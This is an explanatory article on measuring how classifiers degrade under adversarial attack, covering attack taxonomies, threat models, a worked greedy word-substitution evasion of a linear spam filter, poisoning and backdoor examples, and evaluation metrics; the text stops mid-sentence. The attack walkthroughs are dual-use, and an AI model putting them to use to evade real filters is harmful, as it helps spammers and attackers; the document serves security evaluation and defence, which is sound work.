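# Measuring how a classifier's performance degrades under attack

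## Why a test-set score does not measure resistance to attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and labels it spam or legitimate. To build one, engineers usually collect emails, have people label them, and use a learning algorithm to search for a rule that reproduces the labels, instead of writing the rules by hand. The emails the algorithm learns from are called the training set.

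A classifier can label its training set perfectly and still be useless on new data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) mentions the extreme case of a lookup table that stores every training example and cannot classify anything else. Engineers therefore exclude part of the collection from training, as a test set, and count the classifier's errors on it. The share of test examples it gets wrong estimates the generalisation error, which is the expected error rate on new data from the same distribution. When data are scarce, engineers often use cross-validation instead. They split the collection into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each part has served once as the test set, and average the ten results.

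In security work the "positive" class is the malicious one, so a false positive is a legitimate input that the classifier rejects, and a false negative is a malicious input that it accepts. One kind of error can do much more harm than the other. For example, a spam message that reaches the inbox wastes a few seconds, but someone may miss out on a job because the offer went to the spam folder.

### The stationarity assumption

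Test sets and cross-validation both assume stationarity, meaning that the data the classifier meets in use follow the same distribution as the data the engineers collected. The distribution is how often each kind of input, with its true label, turns up. If it doesn't change, the test set is a fair sample of future data. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) explains why more careful resampling does not help when the assumption fails. Cross-validation draws all its training and test sets from one collection, so they all follow that collection's distribution. More folds or a bigger test set give a more precise estimate of performance on data like the collection, but they don't measure performance on data with a different distribution.

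An attacker breaks stationarity by choosing the classifier's inputs. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) models this as a game. The defender picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker picks a procedure for producing inputs. The algorithm then uses a training set to produce a classifier *f*. Next, the attacker's procedure generates the distribution of inputs on which *f* will run, and it may use whatever the attacker knows about the training data and *f*. By contrast, engineers set aside an ordinary test set without reference to *f*, so the faults of *f* cannot have influenced which emails the set contains. If the attacker can also tamper with the training data, the game has an earlier move in which a second procedure shapes the data used to train *f*.

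*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts an example from spam filtering. Filters used to look for telltale words in the text of a message. In 2005 spammers started putting the text inside an attached image, where a text classifier could not read it. A filter's score on messages collected the year before would not have revealed this weakness. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added noise to the images to defeat the extraction.

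Spammers wrote a good part of the messages in a spam collection, but they wrote them to get past earlier filters. None of them were trying to beat the filter that the engineers are now testing, because it did not exist yet.

Distributions also drift without an attacker, as when people start writing about new topics. Biggio and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. For ordinary drift, evaluators check whether a classifier recovers quickly after a change. To evaluate security, they have to determine before deployment which changes an opponent could cause and how much damage each would do.

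### A rare fault that an attacker can use every time

A fault that an attacker could exploit may barely change a test-set score. Suppose that a filter wrongly accepts all spam with a particular unusual combination of layout and wording, and that 1 in 10,000 emails in natural traffic is spam of this kind. The fault then lowers test accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 99.00% to 98.99%.

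Suppose a spam filter misclassifies every email in one small corner of its input space, and 1 in 10,000 emails falls there. The engineers may well never see this flaw, because a test set of 1,000 emails has about a 90% chance of containing no email from the corner (0.9999 to the power 1,000), and a test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. But a spammer who finds the corner can send emails only from there, and the filter's error rate on that spammer's mail is then 100%.

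The figures are only an illustration, but the reasoning is standard. Barreno and colleagues (2010) describe the test-time attacker as someone who tries to concentrate probability on the inputs that harm the defender most. Test error weights each fault by how often it comes up naturally, and the attacker changes those weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on such attacks, adds that in most scenarios the attacker is not limited to naturally occurring inputs.

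The argument holds only if the attacker can find the corner and emails from it still serve the attacker's purpose, which for a spammer means selling something. An attacker trying natural emails at random would need 10,000 attempts on average to hit the corner once. That is too many for a person to try by hand, but a script that can observe which messages get through might manage it in an afternoon. After the first hit, the spammer can reuse what it found until the defender retrains.

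In this calculation, the spammer's email does not need to resemble another email that the filter classifies correctly. Around 2018, much of the research on adversarial examples studied inputs that an attacker makes by slightly altering a correctly classified one. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues thought it unclear how the resulting errors differ, as a security problem, from a classifier's other errors. They do not differ for this spammer, who can use any error that can be found and repeated.

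### Many small changes that all push the same way

Slight alterations also matter because an attacker can choose them so that their effects add up. This is clearest in a classifier that computes a weighted sum. It multiplies each feature of the input, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, by a weight, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, adds the products, and calls the input malicious if the total exceeds a threshold. In this example, the attacker can change each feature by at most *e*.

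An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature that has a positive weight by *e* and raises every feature that has a negative weight by *e*. Each term of the sum then moves in the same direction, and the score falls by

*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Now compare someone who also changes every feature by *e* but tosses a coin for the direction. Most of the changes cancel. The average effect on the score is zero, and because the variances of independent terms add up, the typical size of the effect (its standard deviation) is

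*e* × √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²).

With 10,000 features of equal weight *w*, the attacker can move the score by 10,000 × *e* × *w*, while random changes typically move it by 100 × *e* × *w*. If *w* = 0.01 and *e* = 0.1, the attacker can shift the score by 10, and random changes typically shift it by about 0.1. Random changes would then almost never push an input that scores 5 above the threshold to the other side, because that would take a shift of 50 standard deviations. The attacker can push the same input across the threshold with slightly more than half of the permitted change.

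Equal weights are the most favourable case for the attacker. The ratio of the attacker's effect to that of random noise lies between 1 and the square root of the number of features, and it is close to 1 when a single weight dominates the sum, because the random changes then do not cancel. Still, classifiers that spread their weight over thousands of features are common, and an engineer who tests one by adding random noise to the test set will learn almost nothing about what an attacker with the same budget could do.

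*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used the attacker's half of this calculation to explain why altered inputs fool classifiers. The change in the score can grow in proportion to the number of features, while the largest change to any one feature stays fixed. Each change may be smaller than the precision with which the features are measured, so it should not affect the classification. This argument applies even to a linear classifier, provided its input has enough dimensions, whereas earlier explanations had relied on the supposedly extreme non-linearity of neural networks.

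The alteration must also change the classifier's answer without changing the right answer. A spam message rewritten into a genuine newsletter, for example, is no longer an attack. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for linear rules, such an alteration exists if the input is further from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's boundary. One can exist even when the classifier's boundary is further away, if the classifier's weights point in a very different direction from those of the true rule.

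Emails fit this picture only loosely, because a word is either in a message or not. The natural budget for a spammer is the number of words to add or swap. In the corresponding calculation, a spammer who knows the weights adds the words that push the filter most strongly towards "legitimate", while random editing adds any words. This is the older of the two results. Biggio and Roli trace it to work on spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and by Lowd and Meek shortly afterwards, who showed that a few well-chosen changes could trick a linear filter and leave the message readable.

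### Degradation as a difference of risks

Because a test score leaves out the attacker, the obvious fix is to measure performance with and without the attack and take the difference. The risk of a classifier *f* under a distribution *P*, written *R*(*f*, *P*), is its expected loss when inputs and their true labels come from *P*. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus risk.

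Biggio and colleagues keep three distributions apart: *p*_D for the data that the engineers collected, *p*_tr for the training data and *p*_ts for the data that the classifier faces in use. Without an attack all three coincide. Under attack, *p*_tr or *p*_ts or both may depart from *p*_D. With *f*_D for the classifier that the algorithm learns from clean data, and *f*_tr for the one that it learns from the data as the attacker left them, the degradation is

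*R*(*f*_tr, *p*_ts) − *R*(*f*_D, *p*_D).

A test set or cross-validation estimates the second term. The first term depends on the attack and cannot be estimated from clean data, no matter how much is available.

A test-time attack changes only the inputs, whereas a training-time attack changes the classifier itself, which may later face entirely ordinary inputs. A clean test set can therefore reveal damage from a training-time attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that training-time attacks which lower performance across the board usually show up in the standard metrics, because the drop is large. But a test set misses damage that affects only kinds of input it doesn't contain. A model with a backdoor, a learned response to a trigger pattern that the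 attacker planted through training, can keep its normal test accuracy because no clean input carries the trigger. Similarly, two spam filters with equal test accuracy can perform differently once someone attacks them.

Biggio and colleagues split the distribution into the share of each class and the distribution of inputs within each class, and assume that any part the attack does not target stays the same. A spammer who rewrites spam changes only the inputs within the malicious class, so the false positive rate should not change.

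Suppose a filter has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 3%, and the rewriting raises the false negative rate to 60%. On a test set that is half spam, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 30.5%, a degradation of 28.5 points. On a test set that is one-tenth spam, it rises from 1.2% to 6.9%, a degradation of 5.7 points. The filter and the attack are the same in both cases, and the false negative rate rises by 57 points whatever the proportion of spam. A degradation figure therefore means little unless its author names the measure. The figure also depends on the attack, since a clumsy attack will produce a small figure even on a very fragile classifier.

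### Three axes and eight classes of attack

The distribution that changes, the errors that count and the inputs to average them over all depend on what the attacker is doing. Most later work builds on a three-axis classification of attacks that Barreno and colleagues published in 2006 and revised in 2010.

The influence axis describes what the attacker can reach. A causative, or training-time, attack uses control over training data to influence what the classifier learns. An exploratory, or test-time, attack exploits the classifier without changing its training. The security violation is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs accepted, and an availability attack interferes with legitimate use. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class. Two values on each axis give eight classes, though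 Barreno and colleagues stress that the axes are spectra, especially specificity.

For each pairing of influence and violation, Barreno and colleagues gave a spam-filter example in 2010.

In a training-time integrity attack, a spammer tries to train the filter to accept a message before sending it. If the spam message is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer first sends harmless mail that uses the same words in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot distinguish the two. If it retrains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it will tend to let the spam message through. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain in time, and it is harder when the spam message needs words that strongly suggest spam.

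A training-time availability attack makes a spam filter block legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam when it trains on the messages. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the messages into the training data, but this is often easy because many systems train on everything that arrives.

In the familiar test-time integrity attack, the spammer disguises a message, for instance by swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms. This attack is limited in practice because the spammer may be unable to see whether a message got through, and because a heavily disguised message leads to fewer sales.

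For a test-time availability attack, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who sends out a large campaign with the victim's address in the "From" line. Bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints then pour into the victim's inbox until finding real mail is hopeless. Unlike in the other examples, the filter makes no mistake, because the replies are not spam and it is right to accept them. An error rate would therefore show no degradation, even though the victim's email has become unusable. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this class against the learning component of a system, and suspected that anyone who wants to deny service and cannot touch the training has easier ways to do it. They did describe one that would hit the classifier directly, in which the attacker sends many emails with images to a filter that spends a long time analysing each image. The damage from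 that attack would be measured in processing time.

The third axis splits each example in two.

| Attack | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time, integrity | Prepare the filter to miss one particular spam message | Prepare it to miss any one of many variants |
| Training-time, availability | Block one particular legitimate message | Block a large part of all legitimate mail |
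| Test-time, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Try many campaigns and keep whichever gets through |
| Test-time, availability | Flood one person's inbox | Flood any of several inboxes, for example across an organisation |

The axes correspond fairly directly to parts of the definition of degradation. Influence determines whether the training data, the inputs in use, or both depart from the clean distribution. The violation determines which errors matter most, which for an integrity attack are false negatives. Specificity determines how broad a set of inputs to average over. For an attack on a single message, the average over a whole test set is nearly useless, because one changed answer among 10,000 moves it by a hundredth of a percentage point.

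*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added a third kind of violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to extract confidential information. Such an attack can succeed completely while the classifier still answers correctly, so a difference of risks does not measure it.

Newer papers mostly use the terms "poisoning" and "evasion" where Barreno and colleagues used "causative" and "exploratory", and Biggio and Roli treat the two pairs of terms as equivalent. Their meanings are close, but evasion means altering an input so that the classifier gets it wrong, which leaves out the flooded inbox and the slow image analysis.

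### What "availability" and "targeted" mean in different papers

Two of the taxonomy's words now carry more than one meaning, and both can spoil a comparison of published numbers.

Researchers have used "availability" inconsistently from the start. Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack in 2006 as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. By 2010 the definition had narrowed to denial of service, "usually via false positives". Huang and colleagues used both definitions, giving the broad one in a list and the narrow one in the explanation that follows. Work on poisoning then leaned towards the broad definition. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) gives a higher classification error as its example of an availability violation.

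The 2025 NIST report uses "availability" in two senses. Its glossary defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of other users' ability to get timely and reliable access to a system's outputs or functions. That definition covers delay, and the report lists energy-latency attacks, which increase a model's computing time and energy use. But when Vassilev and colleagues discuss poisoning, they typically use "availability poisoning" to mean indiscriminate degradation of the model on all inputs. One of their examples, an attack that raised a spam filter's false positives, fits both senses.

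Different measures of availability often give different results for the same attack. Suppose an attack raises an email filter's false positive rate from 1% to 31% and leaves its false negative rate unchanged. An author who measures availability by false positives will report a degradation of 30 points, while one who measures it by overall accuracy will report 15 points if half the test emails are legitimate. It makes sense to reserve the term "availability" for attacks that deny legitimate use, and to state each time whether the measure is false positives, overall error or processing time.

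The meaning of "integrity" has also widened, though this has caused less confusion. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as one that makes a system produce predictions that suit the attacker. In a spam filter, these are usually false negatives, but the definition also covers a road-sign classifier, where no class is malicious.

"Targeted" has two meanings. In the taxonomy of 2006 and 2010, it means that the attacker cares about one particular input, such as a single email. In much of the later work on image classifiers, it means that the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit sign" for any stop sign. The difference is easy to miss with a spam filter, which has only one wrong label to give each email. With ten classes there are nine wrong labels, so choosing an input and choosing a wrong label are separate choices.

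Biggio and Roli noticed that "targeted" had two meanings and kept them separate. They used "attack specificity" for which inputs are attacked and "error specificity" for which wrong label the attacker wants. The 2017 poisoning paper had introduced this distinction for classifiers with more than two classes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, offers names that are hard to misread, calling an attack sample-specific or sample-generic, and error-specific or error-generic. These names have not replaced "targeted", which the NIST report still uses in both senses. In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker chooses the class that the model will output, while targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs.

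On the same altered images, the success rate for producing a chosen wrong label can never exceed the success rate for producing any wrong label. Every image that produces the chosen label counts toward both rates, while an image that produces a different wrong label counts only toward the second.

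## Specifying the attack and choosing what to measure

To compute degradation, an evaluator needs inputs from *p*_ts, the distribution the classifier will face under attack, but none exist before deployment. Biggio and colleagues therefore treat a security evaluation as a what-if analysis. Because nobody can predict how many attacks a classifier will face or of what kind, the evaluator assumes a particular attacker, simulates what that attacker would do, and measures how the classifier performs. The result holds only for that attacker, so the evaluator repeats the evaluation for every other attacker who seems likely or dangerous enough to matter.

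Researchers had simulated attacks for years before this framework appeared in 2014. But most of them had built a method for one application and one classifier, so an engineer with a different system had to start again. The framework is a general procedure in four steps:

1. Describe the attacker, and derive the best attack available to them.
2. State how that attack changes the distribution of the training data, the test data or both.
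3. Build training and test sets that follow the changed distributions.
4. Train and test the classifier on them in the usual way.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security engineers call the description of the attacker a threat model. The framework assumes that the attacker is rational, so their goal, knowledge and capability together determine what they will do.

The evaluator defines the attacker's goal as a quantity that the attacker tries to maximize or minimize. For a spammer who wants any spam delivered, this is the share of spam that the filter accepts. A goal such as "breaking the filter" is too vague to show which of two attacks is better.

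For knowledge, the evaluator goes through five items and states whether the attacker has each one:

- the training data;
- the features, meaning the properties of an email that the filter looks at;
- the learning algorithm and the kind of rule it produces;
- the parameters of the trained classifier, such as the weight of each word;
- feedback, such as seeing whether a test message got through.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. Biggio and Roli recommend this kind of attack for worst-case evaluation because it gives an upper bound on the degradation that less informed attackers could cause. The bound holds only if the evaluator finds the best attack that this knowledge permits.

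Barreno and colleagues defend generous assumptions about the attacker, such as a spammer who knows the filter's weights, as common practice in computer security, where it is safer to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) add that a good result against an ignorant attacker depends on keeping the attacker ignorant, which may not be practical. They accept tests against ignorant attackers as a supplement to tests against an attacker who knows at least the features and the learning algorithm.

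In a typical grey-box attack, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but has neither the training data nor the parameters. The attacker collects similar emails, trains a substitute filter on them, designs the attack against the substitute, and then tries it on the real filter. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs. Some authors describe this as an attack with no knowledge, but Biggio and Roli object that the attacker always knows something. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never runs won't fool a detector that monitors what programs do when they run, so the attacker has to know roughly what kind of features the detector uses. An evaluator who describes an attack as "black-box" should therefore list what the attacker is assumed to know.

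Capability covers what the attacker can change. The evaluator states whether the attacker can affect the training data, the test data or both; whether they can change the proportion of each class, for instance by sending more spam; how many and which samples of each class they control; and which features they can alter, and by how much. The application limits how features can be altered. A disguised virus must still work, and features that depend on each other cannot be changed independently. Some malware detectors use counts of the program's instructions as features, and evaluators let the attacker add instructions but not remove them.

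The NIST (2025) taxonomy keeps goals, knowledge and capabilities as headings but sorts some items differently. It lists six capabilities, which are control of the training data, control of the test data, control of the model, control of its source code, query access, and a limit on whether the attacker can choose the labels of training samples. Feedback moves from knowledge to capability, which doesn't affect a measurement as long as the evaluator reports it. Control of the model or its source code matters more, because the 2014 framework describes every attack as a change in data, and someone who edits the filter's weights directly doesn't change any data. The evaluator has to tamper with the model itself to measure such an attack.

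### Deriving the attack

The next task is to find the permitted change that best serves the attacker's goal. This is a hard search problem for many classifiers, but for a linear spam filter it is simple enough to solve by hand.

The filter in the 2014 experiment represents an email as a list of ones and zeros, one for each word in its vocabulary, where 1 means that the word occurs. Its score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, *w*₀, and it labels the email spam if the score is 0 or more. An email that contains none of the filter's words therefore scores *w*₀. The spammer can turn zeros into ones by inserting words that suggest legitimate mail, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, call a good word attack. The spammer can also turn ones into zeros by obfuscating words that suggest spam, for example by writing "che4p" for "cheap", so that the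 filter no longer recognises them. The budget, *n*_max, is the maximum number of words that the spammer may change in each message.

In the best attack, the spammer goes through the vocabulary from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring signs. If a word has a positive weight and is in the message, the spammer obfuscates it. If a word has a negative weight and is missing, the spammer inserts it. The spammer skips all other words, and stops after *n*_max changes or at the end of the list. This greedy method takes the biggest gain available at each step. It finds the best overall solution, which greedy methods often miss, because each change lowers the score by the size of that word's weight, whatever else the spammer changes.

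A toy filter scores messages using five words: "free" (weight 2.0), "meeting" (−1.8), "watch" (1.5), "thanks" (−1.2) and "buy" (0.6), with *w*₀ = −0.4. A spam message contains all of them except "meeting". Its score is 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.5, so the filter catches it.

| *n*_max | Change added at this step | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.5 | Spam |
| 1 | Obfuscate "free" | 0.5 | Spam |
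| 2 | Insert "meeting" | −1.3 | Legitimate |
| 3 | Obfuscate "watch" | −2.8 | Legitimate |
| 4 | Obfuscate "buy" | −3.4 | Legitimate |

The spammer skips "thanks" because it already helps, and a fifth change would only make things worse.

Two changes are enough to get the message through, but an attacker who is allowed ten has a reason to keep lowering the score. If the spammer had obfuscated "free" and "buy" instead, the message would have scored −0.1, and engineers could have caught it by moving the threshold from 0 to −0.5, though with some more false positives. The message that scores −1.3 would still get through. Biggio, Corona and colleagues argue on these grounds that a simulated attacker should aim for the lowest score within the budget, and Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally altered. The smallest change that flips a label is useful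 for showing how sensitive a classifier is.

### Building the attacked data

An attack often leaves some of the data alone. Perhaps only some spammers use the trick, or the attacker controls only a small part of the training set. Biggio and colleagues handle this with a variable *A*, which records for each sample whether the attacker has manipulated it. Each class is then a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples:

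*p*(*X* | *Y*) = *p*(*X* | *Y*, *A* = yes) × *p*(*A* = yes | *Y*) + *p*(*X* | *Y*, *A* = no) × *p*(*A* = no | *Y*).

Here *X* is the input, *Y* is its class, and *p*(*A* = yes | *Y*) is the share of class *Y* that the attacker has manipulated. Untouched samples follow the same distribution as the data the engineers collected, so the evaluator can take them from an ordinary data set. The evaluator still has to specify the proportion of each class, the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and what the manipulated samples look like.

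The share of spam that is manipulated directly affects the measured false negative rate. Suppose a filter misses 3% of untouched spam and 60% of manipulated spam. If spammers manipulate half of their messages, the false negative rate is 31.5%, and if they manipulate all of them, it is 60%. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the author gives the share.

To build the data sets, the evaluator first splits the clean collection into training and test parts with an ordinary method such as cross-validation. If the attack does not touch one of the parts, the evaluator can use it as it is. For the other part, the evaluator sorts the untouched samples into pools by class and simulates a pool of manipulated samples for each class under attack. A sampling algorithm then assembles the new set one sample at a time:

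1. Draw a class at random, using the class proportions under attack.
2. Draw whether the sample is manipulated, using the share for that class.
3. Draw a sample from the matching pool, and leave it in the pool so that it can come up again.
4. Add the sample and its class to the new set, and start again until the set is large enough.

If the evaluator has a formula for one of the distributions, they sample from it in step 3 instead of drawing from a pool. The evaluator then trains the classifier on the training set, measures its performance on the test set, and averages the results over the splits.

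Biggio and colleagues point out that if the simulation turns each spam message into exactly one manipulated version, there can't be more distinct attack messages than spam messages, so a larger test set only repeats them. They also note that in some poisoning attacks, the best new sample depends on everything already in the training set, including earlier attack samples. Because these samples are not independent, the evaluator has to draw the untouched samples first and then add the attack samples one by one.

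The algorithm accepts manipulated samples from any source, so evaluators can reuse older, application-specific simulations. But, as Biggio and colleagues acknowledge, the framework gives only general guidance on how to simulate a good attack.

### The spam-filter experiment

Biggio and colleagues first applied the framework to an engineer's choice among eight spam filters, which combine two types of linear classifier with four vocabulary sizes. One type is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between spam and legitimate mail. The other uses logistic regression, which fits the weights so that the score can be converted into a probability of spam. The vocabularies contain 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words.

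The emails come from the *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, which, according to Cormack and Lynam (2007), contains every message delivered to one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007, 25,220 of them legitimate and 50,199 spam. Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 in order of arrival, trained the models on the first 10,000 and tested them on the next 10,000, so no model could learn from mail that arrived after the mail it was tested on. They took the vocabulary from the training emails alone and kept the words that were most informative about whether an email was spam.

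The attacker wants to maximise the share of spam that the filter accepts. The attacker knows the vocabulary, the kind of rule, every weight and the threshold, so would gain nothing from the training data or feedback. The attacker can change up to *n*_max words of any kind in every spam message of the test set, but cannot change legitimate emails, the training data or the proportion of spam. In the data model, the share of messages manipulated is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The evaluators ran the greedy attack on the lists of ones and zeros that represent the emails, without rewriting any emails.

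The measure takes more explaining. A spam filter usually produces a score as well as a verdict, and NIST's *Overview* of the 2007 competition that used these emails describes both outputs. The verdict depends on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the filter catches more spam but also rejects more legitimate mail. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of spam caught, *TP*, against the false positive rate, *FP*, for every possible threshold. Because rejecting legitimate mail does much more harm than letting spam through, Biggio and colleagues used only the part of the curve with false positive rates up to 10%, and measured the area under it:

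AUC₁₀% = ∫₀^0.1 *TP*(*FP*) d*FP*.

For false positive rates from 0 to 0.1, the area under the ROC curve is 0.1 for a perfect filter and 0.005 for a filter that assigns scores at random. Multiplying the area by ten gives the average share of spam caught over that range.

Without an attack, the eight models perform very similarly, so an ordinary test gives the engineer no reason to prefer any of them. Their performance diverges as *n*_max grows, and logistic regression with 20,000 words does clearly better than the other seven at every budget. Performance eventually falls to zero for all eight, after somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words depending on the model. The filter then catches no spam, even if the engineer is willing to lose a tenth of legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues conclude that the engineer should choose logistic regression with 20,000 words, because it performs about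 as well as the others without an attack and degrades most slowly under one.

The size of the weights may help explain why the models perform differently under attack. An attacker with ten changes can lower the score by the sum of the ten largest weights available. If a message scores 5 and the largest available weights are all 2, three changes get it past the classifier, but if no weight is larger than 0.2, it takes at least 26. Biggio and Roli describe defences against word changes, some from before 2010, that spread the weight more evenly for this reason. A larger vocabulary gives a learning algorithm more words to spread the weight over but doesn't guarantee that it will, and the SVM with 20,000 words did worse than logistic regression with the same vocabulary.

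Against these eight models, the greedy method finds the lowest score that each spam message can reach within the budget, so no other attack with the same budget could get more of the test spam through at any threshold. Evaluators can rarely be sure of this with more complicated classifiers.

Still, the threat model favors the spammer in two ways. Real spammers seldom know the filter's weights, and would probably have to change more words. The experiment also let the attacker add or remove any word without checking whether the email would still work as an advertisement. The range of 30 to 50 words is therefore best read as the number of changes a spammer with perfect knowledge of the filter would need, provided the edited email still works. Biggio and colleagues also note that an empirical evaluation depends on its data, and here the data came from one server over a few weeks. The numbers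 describe linear filters and the spam of 2007, and don't show how many words a spammer would have to change to get past a current filter.

### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance against the attack budget. In the spam experiment, the budget is *n*_max. For a poisoning attack, it is usually the number or share of training samples that the attacker controls, and for altered images it is the largest permitted change to the pixels. The curve starts at the ordinary test score, where the budget is zero.

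The curves of two classifiers can cross, so that the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes less accurate as the attack gets stronger. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers. Something similar happened in the intrusion-detection experiment of the 2014 paper, where the setting with the slightly better clean score fell behind once about 1% of the training data came from the attacker. When curves cross, neither classifier is better at every attack strength, and the engineer has to decide which budgets are realistic for the application. For example, a spammer can append 40 harmless words to almost any message, but cannot obfuscate 40 words in a 30-word message.

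Measuring at a single budget can give a false impression of a defence, because a defence that works against small alterations may fail against larger ones. Biggio and Roli report an experiment with the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 kinds of household object. They tried a defence that rejects any image whose features are far from those of all training images. It worked against small alterations, though it caused some additional errors when there was no attack. It failed against larger alterations, because the features of a manipulated image became indistinguishable from those of the object that the attacker wanted the robot to see. To a human, the picture still looked nothing like that object.

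The evaluator should extend the curve past the largest budget that seems realistic, or until performance can fall no further. Publishing the whole curve also helps, because readers may disagree about which budgets are realistic and can then look up the result for the budget they would choose.

### Matching the measure to the goal

The vertical axis of the curve should show the harm the attacker is trying to do. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a merchant who wants a rival's web shop to mistake its customers for intruders and block them. An evaluator measuring that attack would count blocked customers and could ignore how many real intruders get in.

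| What the attacker wants | Measure | Inputs to count | Fix before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get any malicious inputs accepted | False negative rate | All malicious test inputs | Threshold |
| To block legitimate inputs in general | False positive rate | All legitimate test inputs | Threshold |
| To get chosen inputs accepted or blocked | Attack success rate | The chosen targets | Threshold and list of targets |
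| To cause errors of every kind | False negative and false positive rates, side by side | All test inputs | Threshold |
| To slow the system down | Processing time per input | All inputs, including legitimate ones that have to wait | Hardware, load and time limit |

A targeted attack on one email either works or fails, so an evaluator has to repeat it with many targets to get a success rate. The evaluator should choose the targets before running the attacks, because choosing them after seeing which attacks worked will make the rate too high. The targets should not include spam that the filter already missed without an attack, because the attack did not cause those misses.

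Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Suppose a test set contains 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a filter misses 150 of the spam messages and blocks 50 of the legitimate emails, for an accuracy of 98%. If one attack makes the filter miss another 1,000 spam messages and a different attack makes it block another 1,000 legitimate emails, accuracy falls to 88% in both cases. The first attack is a nuisance for users, who have to delete more spam, but the second takes away a fifth of their legitimate mail, and they may not notice for some time.

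Changes in the two types of error can also cancel out in the accuracy figure. If poisoned training data make the filter more lenient, it might miss 40 more spam messages and block 40 fewer legitimate ones. Accuracy then stays at exactly 98%, even though the attack succeeded. An evaluator who knows how harmful each type of error is can combine the two rates into an expected loss, but readers who weigh the errors differently will still need to see both rates.

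### Fixing the threshold before the attack

False negative and false positive rates both depend on the threshold, so an evaluator who moves it after the attack can shift damage from one to the other. Suppose a spam filter with a threshold of 0 blocks 1% of legitimate mail and misses 3% of spam. A spammer then finds changes that lower every spam message's score by 2. At the original threshold, the false negative rate rises from 3% to 60% and the false positive rate stays at 1%.

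Now suppose the evaluator looks at the attacked messages and lowers the threshold to −2. The false negative rate returns to 3%, and a table that lists only false negatives will show no degradation. But if 20% of legitimate emails score above −2, the filter now blocks them. The evaluator also chose this threshold knowing which incoming messages were disguised spam, which the engineers would not have known when the attack began. In practice, engineers might well lower the threshold once users complain. That recovery is worth measuring too, as a separate result that gives both error rates before and after the change.

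A fixed threshold also provides a simple check. If an attack that alters only spam appears to change the false positive rate on the same legitimate emails, the experiment contains a mistake.

The partial area in the spam experiment averages over many thresholds, but it is still a fair measure there. The false positive rate at each threshold depends only on the scores of legitimate emails, which the attack did not change. A false positive rate of 1% therefore corresponds to the same threshold before and after the attack, so the engineers could have chosen the thresholds in advance. But an engineer who wants to lose no more than one legitimate email in 1,000 will use only the first hundredth of the range of false positive rates that the area covers, and a model with a large area could still do badly there. The biometric experiment in the same paper avoided this problem by comparing false acceptances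 at the same rate of genuine acceptances.

For training-time attacks, the evaluator should keep the procedure for choosing the threshold fixed, rather than the threshold itself. If a filter that retrains on poisoned data would also reset its threshold on that data in use, the evaluator should let it do so. The area under the ROC curve can be misleading here because it depends only on how the filter ranks the emails. If poisoning raises every email's score by 1, the ranking and the area stay the same. But if the filter's threshold stays at 0, it will now block all the legitimate mail that used to score between −1 and 0.

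## Test-time attacks that get malicious inputs accepted

The greedy method finds the best way to disguise a message from a linear spam filter. It fails for a neural network, where the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so the evaluator has to search for a good alteration.

Most search methods come from research on image classifiers, which have classes such as "cat" and "lorry". None of these classes is malicious, so researchers measure every kind of error. The methods also apply to malware detectors if the evaluator allows only changes that leave the malware working.

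### Robust accuracy

The evaluator first defines the set of altered inputs that the attacker may submit. Image files store colour values from 0 to 255, which engineers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The most common rule lets the attacker move each value by at most *ε*. With *ε* = 8/255, each value may go up or down by eight of the original steps. For an image *x* with values *x*₁ to *x*_d, the allowed set is

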